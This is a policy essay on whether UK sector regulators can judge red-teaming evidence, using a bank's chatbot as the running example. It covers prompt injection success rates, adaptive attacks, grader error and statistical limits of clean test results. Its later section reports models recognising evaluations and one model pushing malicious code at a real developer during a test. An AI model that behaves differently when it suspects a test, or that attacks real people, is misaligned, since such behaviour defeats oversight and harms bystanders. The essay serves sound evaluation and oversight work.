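# Can sector regulators without AI expertise judge whether red teaming was adequate?

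## Red teaming and the choice to leave AI to existing regulators

Red teaming an AI system means attacking or misusing it, under agreed rules, to find harmful behaviour before others do. A tester might spend a week trying to get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, first by asking outright, then by posing as a member of staff, then by hiding the request in a document the chatbot is asked to summarise. The firm fixes what it can, writes up the results and, increasingly, shows them to a regulator as evidence that the system is safe. In the United Kingdom that will usually be a sector regulator, a public body that supervises one industry, such as finance or medical devices, whatever technology the industry uses. A financial regulator's staff may know a great deal about banks but have no experience of attacking a language model.

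Red teaming is much older than AI. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces its roots to warfare and religious settings centuries ago, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union against a "blue team" that played the United States. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for modelling an adversary and mapping a system's weak points as that adversary would see them. They distinguished this from penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, though the two often overlap in practice. Wood and Duggan, writing in that older tradition, warned that red teaming is not an audit, and that people may share less about their vulnerabilities if they think it is one. A supervisor who asks for red-teaming results as proof of safety makes the exercise more like an audit.

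The term "red teaming" broadened when people applied it to AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". The definition covered discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as misuse. Feffer and colleagues found that almost anything could fit under it. They compared six exercises from the first wave of chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some organisations ran a single round, while others returned repeatedly to the areas that looked worst. The testers included hand-picked experts, crowd workers, members of the public at a live event, and other language models. Organisations published examples of harmful behaviour from only half of the exercises. The researchers thought red teaming was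 worth doing, but concluded that presenting it as an answer to every safety concern came close to "security theater". A regulator therefore learns very little from a firm's statement alone that it has red-teamed its system.

### The model and the product

Much of the confusion comes from which system the testers examined. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, trained on a very large amount of data, that other firms can put into their own products. The developer is the company that builds the model. The deployer is the firm that puts it into a product or service, and is usually the firm that the sector regulator supervises. For example, a bank that licenses a language model for its customer helpline is a deployer.

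The bank adds standing instructions, its own documents, filters on what goes in and out, and perhaps a connection to account records when it turns the model into a helpline. Each addition changes what an attacker can do. A model that behaves well on its own may leak data once it can look up accounts, while a filter may stop something that the bare model would have done. The developer's red team typically looks for harms that any user anywhere might cause, such as help with making a weapon, and has no reason to check whether the model will give a British pensioner unsuitable investment advice. Good results for a model therefore do not carry over to the product built on it, nor do results for last year's product once it has a new model inside. Feffer and colleagues begin their list of questions for planning red-teaming exercises by asking which version is being tested, with what fine-tuning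 (further training for a particular use), behind which guardrails, and at what stage of its life.

The split also determines whom a regulator can question. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to spot the risks. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a UK regulator may end up asking a bank about tests that a company in California ran on a model whose internals the bank has never seen.

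The regulator wants assurance from either firm, which here means testing, audit or certification that gives someone outside a system justified confidence in a claim about it. Red teaming can provide part of that assurance, depending on the claim.

### Principles in place of an AI law

Principles-based regulation states outcomes or broad duties and leaves firms to choose, and justify, how they meet them. Britain's Conservative government chose it for AI in a white paper of March 2023. As Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, ministers created no general AI regulator. They asked the existing ones to interpret five principles within the powers they already had:

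1. safety, security and robustness
2. transparency and explainability
3. fairness
4. accountability and governance
5. contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right

The principles have no statutory force of their own. Red teaming relates mainly to the principle of safety, security and robustness, which does not specify how much red teaming a firm should do.

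The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, already worked this way. The FCA calls its approach "principles-based and focused on outcomes" and plans no extra rules for AI. It points firms to existing duties, such as the duty to design products that meet the needs of their target customers. That duty doesn't specify how many attacks a chatbot must withstand, so the firm picks a test and argues that it is enough, and the regulator has to judge the argument. An inspector with little knowledge of AI could enforce a rule that named a test and a pass mark, because the expertise would have gone into writing the rule. Under principles, supervisors need that expertise when they assess firms, and they need it in every sector at once.

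In 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper and kept its plan to leave AI to existing regulators. According to the vendor Glacis, the government told the main regulators to publish their approaches to AI by 30 April 2024, allocated £10 million to build up their expertise, and left open the possibility of binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. These regulators included the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which oversees medical devices. Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide* reports that the regulators published their approaches on that date.

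Labour took office that summer and left the regulators in charge, but wanted them to play a different role. *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, contrasts the white paper, which envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, in which the government encouraged them to promote innovation. The firm also points out that foundation models cut across every sector, which makes them hard for any one regulator to oversee, and adds that this matters less if the regulators' job is mainly promotional. That is fair, but the difficulty still matters when the public relies on a regulator to catch an unsafe system.

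### Where legislation stands

BusinessCloud reported at the time that the new government's first King's Speech, the list of planned laws that opens a session of Parliament, included a pledge to seek legislation on the most powerful models. No such bill followed. A private member's bill to create an AI Authority got no further than its first reading in the House of Lords in 2025, according to *Part 1* of the law firm RPC's guide to AI regulation. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister then responsible, gave the government's reasoning in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*: AI has so many applications that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use.

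The King's Speech of May 2026 did not change this. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of them an AI bill. The closest is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would strengthen the duty on listed regulators to consider economic growth. It would also let government temporarily relax existing rules so that firms can try out new products, including AI, under supervision. Ministers insist that the safety duties stay intact, but a regulator overseeing such a trial would still have to decide how far to trust a firm's safety evidence while some of the ordinary rules are suspended.

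Since then, the government's tone has changed more than the law. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July and gave Narayan a more senior post with a seat at Cabinet. In September a government spokesperson said "we should not assume" the existing framework will always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan told Parliament in a written statement that the country cannot rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists that tests the most advanced models, often before release. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against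 AI cyber threats*). Smith reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

Two parliamentary committees want much more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the present law "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework and noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on the voluntary cooperation of the companies it tests. Ministers replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, stressing the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. Ten days later Burnham told senior MPs that international agreement on common principles should come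 before a national AI law. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the government has set no timetable for such a law.

Most of this autumn's activity concerns frontier AI companies and the security of essential services. Sector regulators are still responsible for systems such as a bank's helpline or a hospital's scan-reading software, as set out in the 2023 white paper.

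### Other countries

Other countries besides Britain rely on regulators they already have. Prabhakar and colleagues reviewed the law in eight jurisdictions up to 15 August 2026. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute; federal agencies used their existing powers in their own sectors, and states supplied many of the binding rules. Singapore combined sector law with voluntary frameworks, including AI Verify, a testing and reporting scheme meant to make companies' claims easier to examine. Japan passed an AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, under which the government can request information and disclose noncompliance but cannot fine a private firm. The European Union instead imposed duties specific to AI. Under its AI Act, in force since August 2024, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and monitor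 performance after sale, and developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. A regulation adopted in 2026 revised the schedule for several of the high-risk obligations. The Act also depends on technical standards that were still incomplete, so European authorities face the same difficulty in judging whether a firm tested enough, though they have a clearer legal right to ask.

### Three questions inside one

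Suppose a bank wants to launch an assistant that runs on a licensed model. It reports that an outside team made 4,000 attempts over two weeks to extract account data or get unlawful investment advice, and that twenty succeeded. After the bank made fixes, none of the twenty attacks still works, and the bank concludes that the assistant is safe to launch. To judge whether that testing was adequate, the regulator has to answer three questions that require different knowledge.

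Whether the testing happened as described is a question about facts and records: who the testers were, what their contract required, whether logs of the 4,000 attempts exist, and whether the version they attacked is the one customers will use. Supervisors in every industry ask questions of this kind. They may need some help reading the logs, but the inquiry takes the same kind of thinking as any inspection. Access to the records is more likely to be the obstacle, particularly where the developer holds them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among its ten gaps.

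Whether red teaming was adequate depends on the claim it is meant to support. "Safe to launch" is a far larger claim than "these twenty attacks no longer work". To judge the gap between them, someone has to know which kinds of attack exist, which tend to succeed against this sort of model, how hard a capable attacker would try, and whether a fix has removed a weakness or only blocked one wording of the request. The number of attempts is not enough to judge this. In one of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers under time pressure kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. An exercise like that can include many attempts and still leave the harder areas untested. A reader who does not know what those areas are will not notice that they are missing, so AI knowledge matters most for this part of the assessment.

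Whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a sector depends on who gets hurt, whether anyone can undo the harm, what the law tolerates, and what happens to people if the product stays off the market. Skill at attacking models does not answer these questions. A bank can often refund a loss, but the trade-off is different for software that reads medical scans. The Prime Minister's Office says that nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the past year went more than four weeks without a report, and that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around ten per cent. A tool that sometimes fails may still be better for patients than a long wait. Weighing harms against benefits is part of a medical regulator's job, but not a red team's. However, national policy gives these regulators little help. The first gap on the committee's list is the lack of definitions of acceptable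 harm and risk thresholds.

The division is not absolute. Judging whether the testing was adequate also takes sector knowledge, since a team cannot imitate an attacker without knowing how people actually use the system, and a clinician may think of a dangerous misuse that no AI specialist would. Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, in turn, depends on an estimate of that risk, which comes from the testing. A regulator that knows its industry thoroughly but cannot judge the tests may therefore base its decision on an estimate that the tests never supported.

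## What makes red teaming adequate and what a clean result proves

Red teaming is adequate when its scope, effort and method support the safety claim based on it. Suppose the bank with the new assistant replaces its claim of "safe to launch" with a narrower one, that after the fixes an outsider cannot get the assistant to reveal a customer's account data. It pays for 300 new attacks, and none succeeds. How strongly this result supports the claim depends first on the testers' method.

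### How an exercise can go wrong

A red-teaming exercise starts from a threat model, which states who might misuse the system, with what skill and access, and what harm would follow. For a bank's assistant, the attacker might be a fraudster who already has a customer's name and date of birth and can spend a few evenings trying. If the bank writes down only "harmful outputs", the testers may spend their time trying to make the assistant say something offensive, and 300 failed attempts will reveal nothing about whether account data is safe. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses the example of a banking chatbot to argue that the score can mislead unless the attacks concern banking.

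The threat model also has to cover indirect attacks. Without ever talking to the assistant, an attacker can plant instructions in a document or email that it will read later, which is called prompt injection. How often this works depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A bank whose assistant clicks through account screens therefore could not use the coding result as evidence that the assistant resists these attacks.

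The choice of testers determines which weaknesses a red team looks for. In the early exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, subject experts usually had fewer time limits than crowd workers and explored different risks in more detail. When language models carried out the attacks, the software that scored the replies had been trained on datasets covering only certain kinds of offensive language. The bank needs people who know how account fraud works as well as people who know how models fail. It may also need people who can attack in Polish or Urdu, since most testing is still in English (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*).

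Limited access can make even a good team's test inadequate. If the bank understandably disconnects the account records during the test, the testers can't try the main route to the harm it is worried about. If they can reach only the model on its own, they haven't tested the helpline at all. Majumdar and colleagues think this mistake is widespread, with the field concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the systems around them. Developers also limit what outsiders can access.

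Adequacy also depends on effort, which includes time, tools, computing power and the number of attempts. In the prompt-injection contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a defence built on a text classifier, and 506 against one that used a language model as a judge, though the number varied very widely between teams. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts could easily have passed a system that a more persistent one would have broken. Some testers of frontier models told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts in advance, because a firm that can stop whenever it likes can stop while the figure looks good.

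A person, or more often another AI model, must then grade the answers. Suppose the assistant replies that it cannot discuss the account, but adds that the last payment went to a garage in Leeds. A grader that looks for refusals will mark this answer as safe. When a result is clean, the errors that matter are unsafe answers graded as safe, and nobody sees them unless a person rereads a sample of the answers that passed.

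Fixing and retesting come last, and Majumdar and colleagues regard an exercise without them as "performative". They want firms to track every finding, fix the riskiest first and check that each fix has caused no new problem. A fix may block only the wording of the original attack, so the retest needs new attacks, preferably from people who know what the bank changed. Retest results also go out of date. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an attack that beat one commercial model every time but later stopped working. The paper could not establish whether the provider had changed the model. The change favoured the defender, but a bank that rents its model could just as easily find that a good result no longer holds, even though the bank itself has changed nothing.

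### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the bank avoided all of these mistakes, so that the 300 attempts resemble real attacks, the grader makes no errors, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that all 300 attempts fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. So if 1% of attacks succeed, the test still has about a 5% chance of a clean result.

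Statisticians usually set the cutoff at 5%. The 95% upper limit is the highest success rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time, and for *n* clean attempts it is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). The bank's limit is 3/300, or 1%. If it had only rerun the twenty attacks that worked before the fixes, the limit would be about 14%, even on the generous assumption that those twenty were a random sample of all possible attacks. The same calculation applies to published results. Anthropic reported no successful prompt injections against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios count as independent trials, it is also compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

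Whether a 1% success rate is tolerable depends on how often people try. If 1,000 people a month make one attempt each, about ten will succeed at that rate. A single attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The bank's 300 failed attempts don't rule out either outcome, though the true rate may be far lower than 1%.

The assumptions were generous as well. If the grader misses 40% of harmful outputs, a 1% limit on the successes it would catch becomes a limit of 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%, on all successes. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because testers tend to think of a few dozen ideas and reword each of them, and if one wording fails, the others probably will too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number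 of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of attempts per idea and ρ the correlation between them. With thirty ideas, ten wordings of each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the bank's 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security firm APIsec, warns that this is only an approximation, but positive correlation certainly reduces the information the attempts provide.

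| Assumptions about the 300 clean attempts | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes a month at that limit, from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect grader | 1.0% | 10 |
| Grader misses 40% of harmful outputs | 1.7% | 17 |
| Thirty ideas with ten wordings each | 1.9% | 19 |
| Both problems together | 3.2% | 32 |

More testing lowers the limit, though slowly. Getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent clean attempts, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. Kaur also considers a cautious regulator who thinks an unsafe launch is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks a product is equally likely to fail at a given rate or at half that rate. To accept the lower rate, this regulator would need 915 clean attempts if the given rate is 1%, and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

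Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, the largest had 2,100 items. Kaur still considers such tests useful for some harms. If a harm would be fairly common if it existed at all, a clean run of a few hundred items is substantial evidence that it is absent. For rare and serious harms, no test of practical size can produce enough failures. For a bank, unsuitable savings advice would probably be a common harm, and emptying a stranger's account a rare one.

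### Attackers who learn

Real attackers read the refusal, think about it and try something else, so their attempts are not independent.

Dependence between attempts can also lower an attacker's chance of success. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% and 99%. The average probably mixes easy targets, which attackers breach within a few attempts, with hard ones that withstand many. For the same reason, the 63% chance calculated for the bank's persistent attacker is only a rough guide.

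Adaptation to a particular defence is a much bigger problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into something it should refuse). The designers of most had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing against a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated attacker. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose for each defence the method they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated methods proposed attacks, scored the responses and used the scores to improve the next round. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Two that had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks let through over 95% of the adaptive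 ones. Between them, the contestants succeeded in every scenario, whereas the fixed attacks had succeeded in none.

These figures can't be used to predict what would happen to a bank, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not what breaking it would cost. But their experiment does undermine any inference that a defence will resist attackers because it resisted a known list of attacks. Several studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero failed in roughly one in three episodes once the attacker adapted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed against up to 50% of adaptive ones. Part of that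 gap may come from the study's design, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 vulnerable cases, since running everything would have cost too much.

Some systems do withstand attack. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an automated attacker found a reliable way past GPT-4.1-mini's best defence within 50 queries, but failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a defence that sits outside the model and applies fixed rules to what it may do. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without the rules and 4.2% with them, and an attack written to get round the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one such attack, on a small model, and say that stronger ones remain untested. Still, the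 approach makes sense for a bank. If the bank's own software lets the assistant open only the account of the customer who has logged in, it matters much less what someone gets the model to attempt.

Adaptation also changes what counts as a trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Suppose the bank's 300 attempts came from three experts working this way. The bank then has only three trials, and if all three attacks failed, the upper limit on the chance that the next campaign of the same kind succeeds is about 63%.

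Kaur shows that a few good campaigns can provide stronger evidence than thousands of routine prompts. Suppose a team breaks into 90% of badly protected systems and only 10% of well protected ones. If it fails to break into the bank's system, the odds that the system is badly protected fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm would need around 4,400 prompts to match that. If a team breaks into 90% of badly protected systems and 85% of well protected ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third, even though its overall success rate is higher. These percentages are illustrative, but a firm could measure real ones by having its testers attack a system with a known weakness and recording how often they find it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference systems but almost never publish the result.

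Without a check of that kind, a large number of failed attacks may only reflect the attackers' limited abilities. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a system that had survived 6,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and typical of real attackers, they would have put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.05%. Willison still advised against using such a system wherever a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because somebody with a more sophisticated approach might come along.

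### Why attack success rates do not compare

A supervisor who receives reports from a dozen banks often cannot meaningfully rank them by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a grader counts as having produced the harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Most of them work at Microsoft, and their examples come from research on jailbreaks, but the same problems apply to banks' reports.

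Many researchers calculate the success rate by counting goals, such as "obtain a customer's balance", rather than attempts, and record a success if any attempt at the goal works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Two banks with identical assistants could therefore report 1% and 60% if one made a single attempt at each goal and the other made 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published claim that a method with an 89% success rate was better than a rival with 31%, although the first method had 392 tries at each request and the rival had one. They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers more random. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best of the elaborate methods in an earlier study of the same model had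 scored 88%, though with a different grader.

A test may mislead because its prompts were poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" prompts about political activities from a well-known evaluation and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A system that sensibly answered them all would have looked dangerous. A bank could also unintentionally make its system look safer than it is by padding the test with crude requests that any model would refuse.

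Graders also distort the figures, though less obviously. The expected success rate in a report is the true rate multiplied by the share of real successes that the grader catches, plus the rate of safe answers multiplied by the share that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example with two equally unsafe systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. One system scores 46% and the other 60%. These scores imply that the grader caught 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of safe ones from the first system, compared with 90% and 30% from the second. Even a fairly accurate grader can therefore make one bank's system look worse than another's when the two are equally unsafe.

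Published reports rarely contain enough detail to correct for any of this. Kaur cites the model card (a developer's public description of a model) for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but readers can't tell what share of those answers were harmful, which matters because customers receive individual answers. In nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both its numerator and its denominator. Developers also measure different things. According to a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 report on Opus 4.8 covers prompt injection in four settings and shows how the attacks' success rate rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covers one setting, uses known attacks and gives a single score. VentureBeat found no published injection test for Google's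 Gemini 3 models.

A comparison can still be sound if both systems are tested with the same threat model, number of attempts and counting method, and if the grader has been checked on each system. A bank comparing its assistant before and after a fix can meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming was never meant to produce a rate. For example, one leaked balance that the testers can reproduce shows that the assistant leaks, whatever the rate.

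### Models that suspect a test

The argument so far has assumed that a system behaves in a test as it does in use, which is no longer a safe assumption with recent models. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a report on whether people can still oversee what AI agents do. In one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

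A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure when that suspicion changes its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say which way the awareness pushed the model, or how far. Readers therefore know to give the results less weight, but not how much less.

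Specialists with full access to the evidence have not settled what better behaviour in a test proves. In July 2026, during a cyber test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. Newer models behaved better afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being in a test.

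When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, but its bad behaviour loses little of its value as evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real.

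These figures concern powerful models acting on their own, and none comes from a bank's helpline. The danger in the bank's threat model is a human fraudster who fools the assistant. Test awareness matters less for that threat, although a model that recognises an obvious test may be more guarded than it would be with a customer. It matters more once the bank lets the assistant move money or change account details by itself. In either case, the bank can make the test as realistic as possible, for example by giving the test accounts plausible names and balances.

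### How far experts agree on a standard

In 2024 almost everyone in the field thought developers should red-team, but there was little agreement on how. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey of staff at leading AI laboratories in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Their own review found no agreed criteria for judging an exercise and no standard for reporting the results. They list questions for organisers, including what level of risk is acceptable and whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, but leave the answers open.

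Researchers have since broadly agreed, in the studies described above, that a credible exercise has a stated threat model, lets the attackers adapt, and reports the number of attempts and the reliability of the grader. Kaur has turned much of this into a reporting form with more than twenty fields, and says that developers already have most of the information it requires.

The remaining disagreements are about what red teaming is for. Nasr and colleagues regard fixed lists of attacks as a misleading way to show that a defence is robust, while Kaur defends such lists as evidence about common harms. Both can be right, since a list may show that ordinary requests rarely go wrong but reveal little about what a determined opponent could do. Majumdar and colleagues take a broader view, in which red teaming begins before anyone has built anything, with the question of whether the product needs AI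 at all. An upper confidence limit cannot help answer that question. No one in this literature specifies how many attempts, or what success rate, would be good enough for a bank.

Formal standards are at an early stage. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a general overview of AI testing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), in November 2025. They added the part on red teaming, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, to their work programme in April 2025, and the German standards body DIN lists it as an approved work item, which is an early stage in developing a standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover systems that take text prompts and produce text, which includes most chatbots. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Singapore proposed it, and a working group has prepared a draft. Europe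 has moved faster on security. At the end of 2025 the standards institute ETSI published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI systems. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (2026) reads them as a strong signal in favour of security testing, though HackerOne has a commercial interest in such testing.

Part 7 will give guidance on planning and carrying out an exercise, and on documenting and reporting the results. Its published scope includes no minimum effort or pass mark. A bank could follow the guidance fully and still have to persuade its regulator that 300 attempts were enough.

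## Which evidence a non-specialist can check

A supervisor who has never attacked a language model can still check a surprising amount of the evidence a bank submits to show that its AI assistant was adequately red teamed. A thorough file contains the test plan, the testers' qualifications and contract, logs of their conversations with the assistant, the findings, the fixes, the retests, and a senior manager's statement that the assistant is fit to launch.

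If the bank licenses its model, the developer will probably contribute little to the file. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI typically asks its outside testers to record the prompt and response for each finding, along with the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. A developer might then disclose only which versions it tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples. A supervisor can learn from these examples what a failure looks like, but not how often failures occur.

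### Sorting the file by reader

Majumdar and colleagues divide the work of red teaming by expertise. Technical teams are best placed to find weaknesses in a model, policy experts to spot conflicts with regulation, and domain specialists to judge the effects on real people. The work of reading the results should be divided in a similar way, and almost every item in the file raises questions for each kind of reader.

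| Item | Anyone careful | Someone who knows the sector | An AI specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Did the bank write it before testing began, and did the testers follow it? | Does it cover the harms that customers actually face? | Does it include the attacks most likely to work on this system? |
| Testers' qualifications and contract | Are the references genuine, and who paid? | Have the testers worked with customers like these? | Are they skilled attackers? |
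| Logs | Do the dates, version and number of attempts match the report? | Do any answers graded as safe contain bad advice? | Did the testers adapt their attacks, or reword a few ideas? |
| Findings | Does each have a transcript and a risk level? | Does the risk level fit the harm? | Do several findings share one cause? |
| Fixes | Does each have a date and a named person responsible? | Has the fix made the service worse for customers? | Has it removed the weakness or blocked one wording? |
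| Retests | Did they use the version that is going live? | Do the remaining failures matter? | Were the new attacks different enough from the old ones? |
| Signed statement | Who signed it, and what exactly did they declare? | Does the signatory have the authority to delay the launch? | Does the evidence support the technical claims? |

A non-specialist should spend the most time on the logs, because the bank has had the least opportunity to tidy them up. The supervisor should choose which conversations to read. Suppose a supervisor picks 100 answers at random from those the grader passed, and an experienced debt adviser finds nothing wrong with any of them. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the passed answers could still be bad, but the supervisor has some evidence about the grader that did not come from the bank.

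This works less well for an assistant that takes actions. If it can move money, its logs will include commands to other software, and the debt adviser will need help reading them. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. Some work will therefore probably move from the table's middle column to its right-hand one.

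A non-specialist should be able to check whether a red team was independent. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (Janssen, 2026) lists five conditions that compromise a red team: it reports to the person promoting the project, management can narrow its scope after commissioning it, it has a financial interest in the project going ahead, management can edit its findings, or it cannot report that someone refused it access. Janssen is a consultant who designed the list for company boards reviewing their AI strategy, and nobody has yet tested the design in practice. Still, a supervisor could ask a bank about each condition without knowing what a language model is, and could settle most of them from the contract and earlier drafts of the report.

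The signed statement is weak evidence about the assistant, since a manager can sign something false while believing it. It does establish who is answerable, but a manager who signs "We tested in line with our policy" commits to far less than one who signs "An outsider cannot obtain a customer's balance".

### Two reports on one chatbot

Suppose the bank's assistant also talks to customers who are behind on their payments, and the supervisor receives two reports on it. For Report A, software sent the assistant 5,000 separate prompts, and 0.2% of them produced a harmful answer. For Report B, debt advisers and security specialists spent 200 hours with the assistant and recorded 14 findings. The bank has fixed and retested 11 of them.

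Report A looks much stronger because it has a large sample and a failure rate close to zero, which a busy supervisor can copy into a summary. Report B lists fourteen problems, three of them still unfixed, and gives no failure rate.

A regulator can learn more by asking the bank what the 5,000 prompts were about. The bank might reply that most came from a public collection on weapons, hate speech and malware. Suppose only 200 concerned money or debt, and those 200 produced all ten harmful answers. The failure rate on the assistant's subject is then 5%, 25 times the headline figure of 0.2%.

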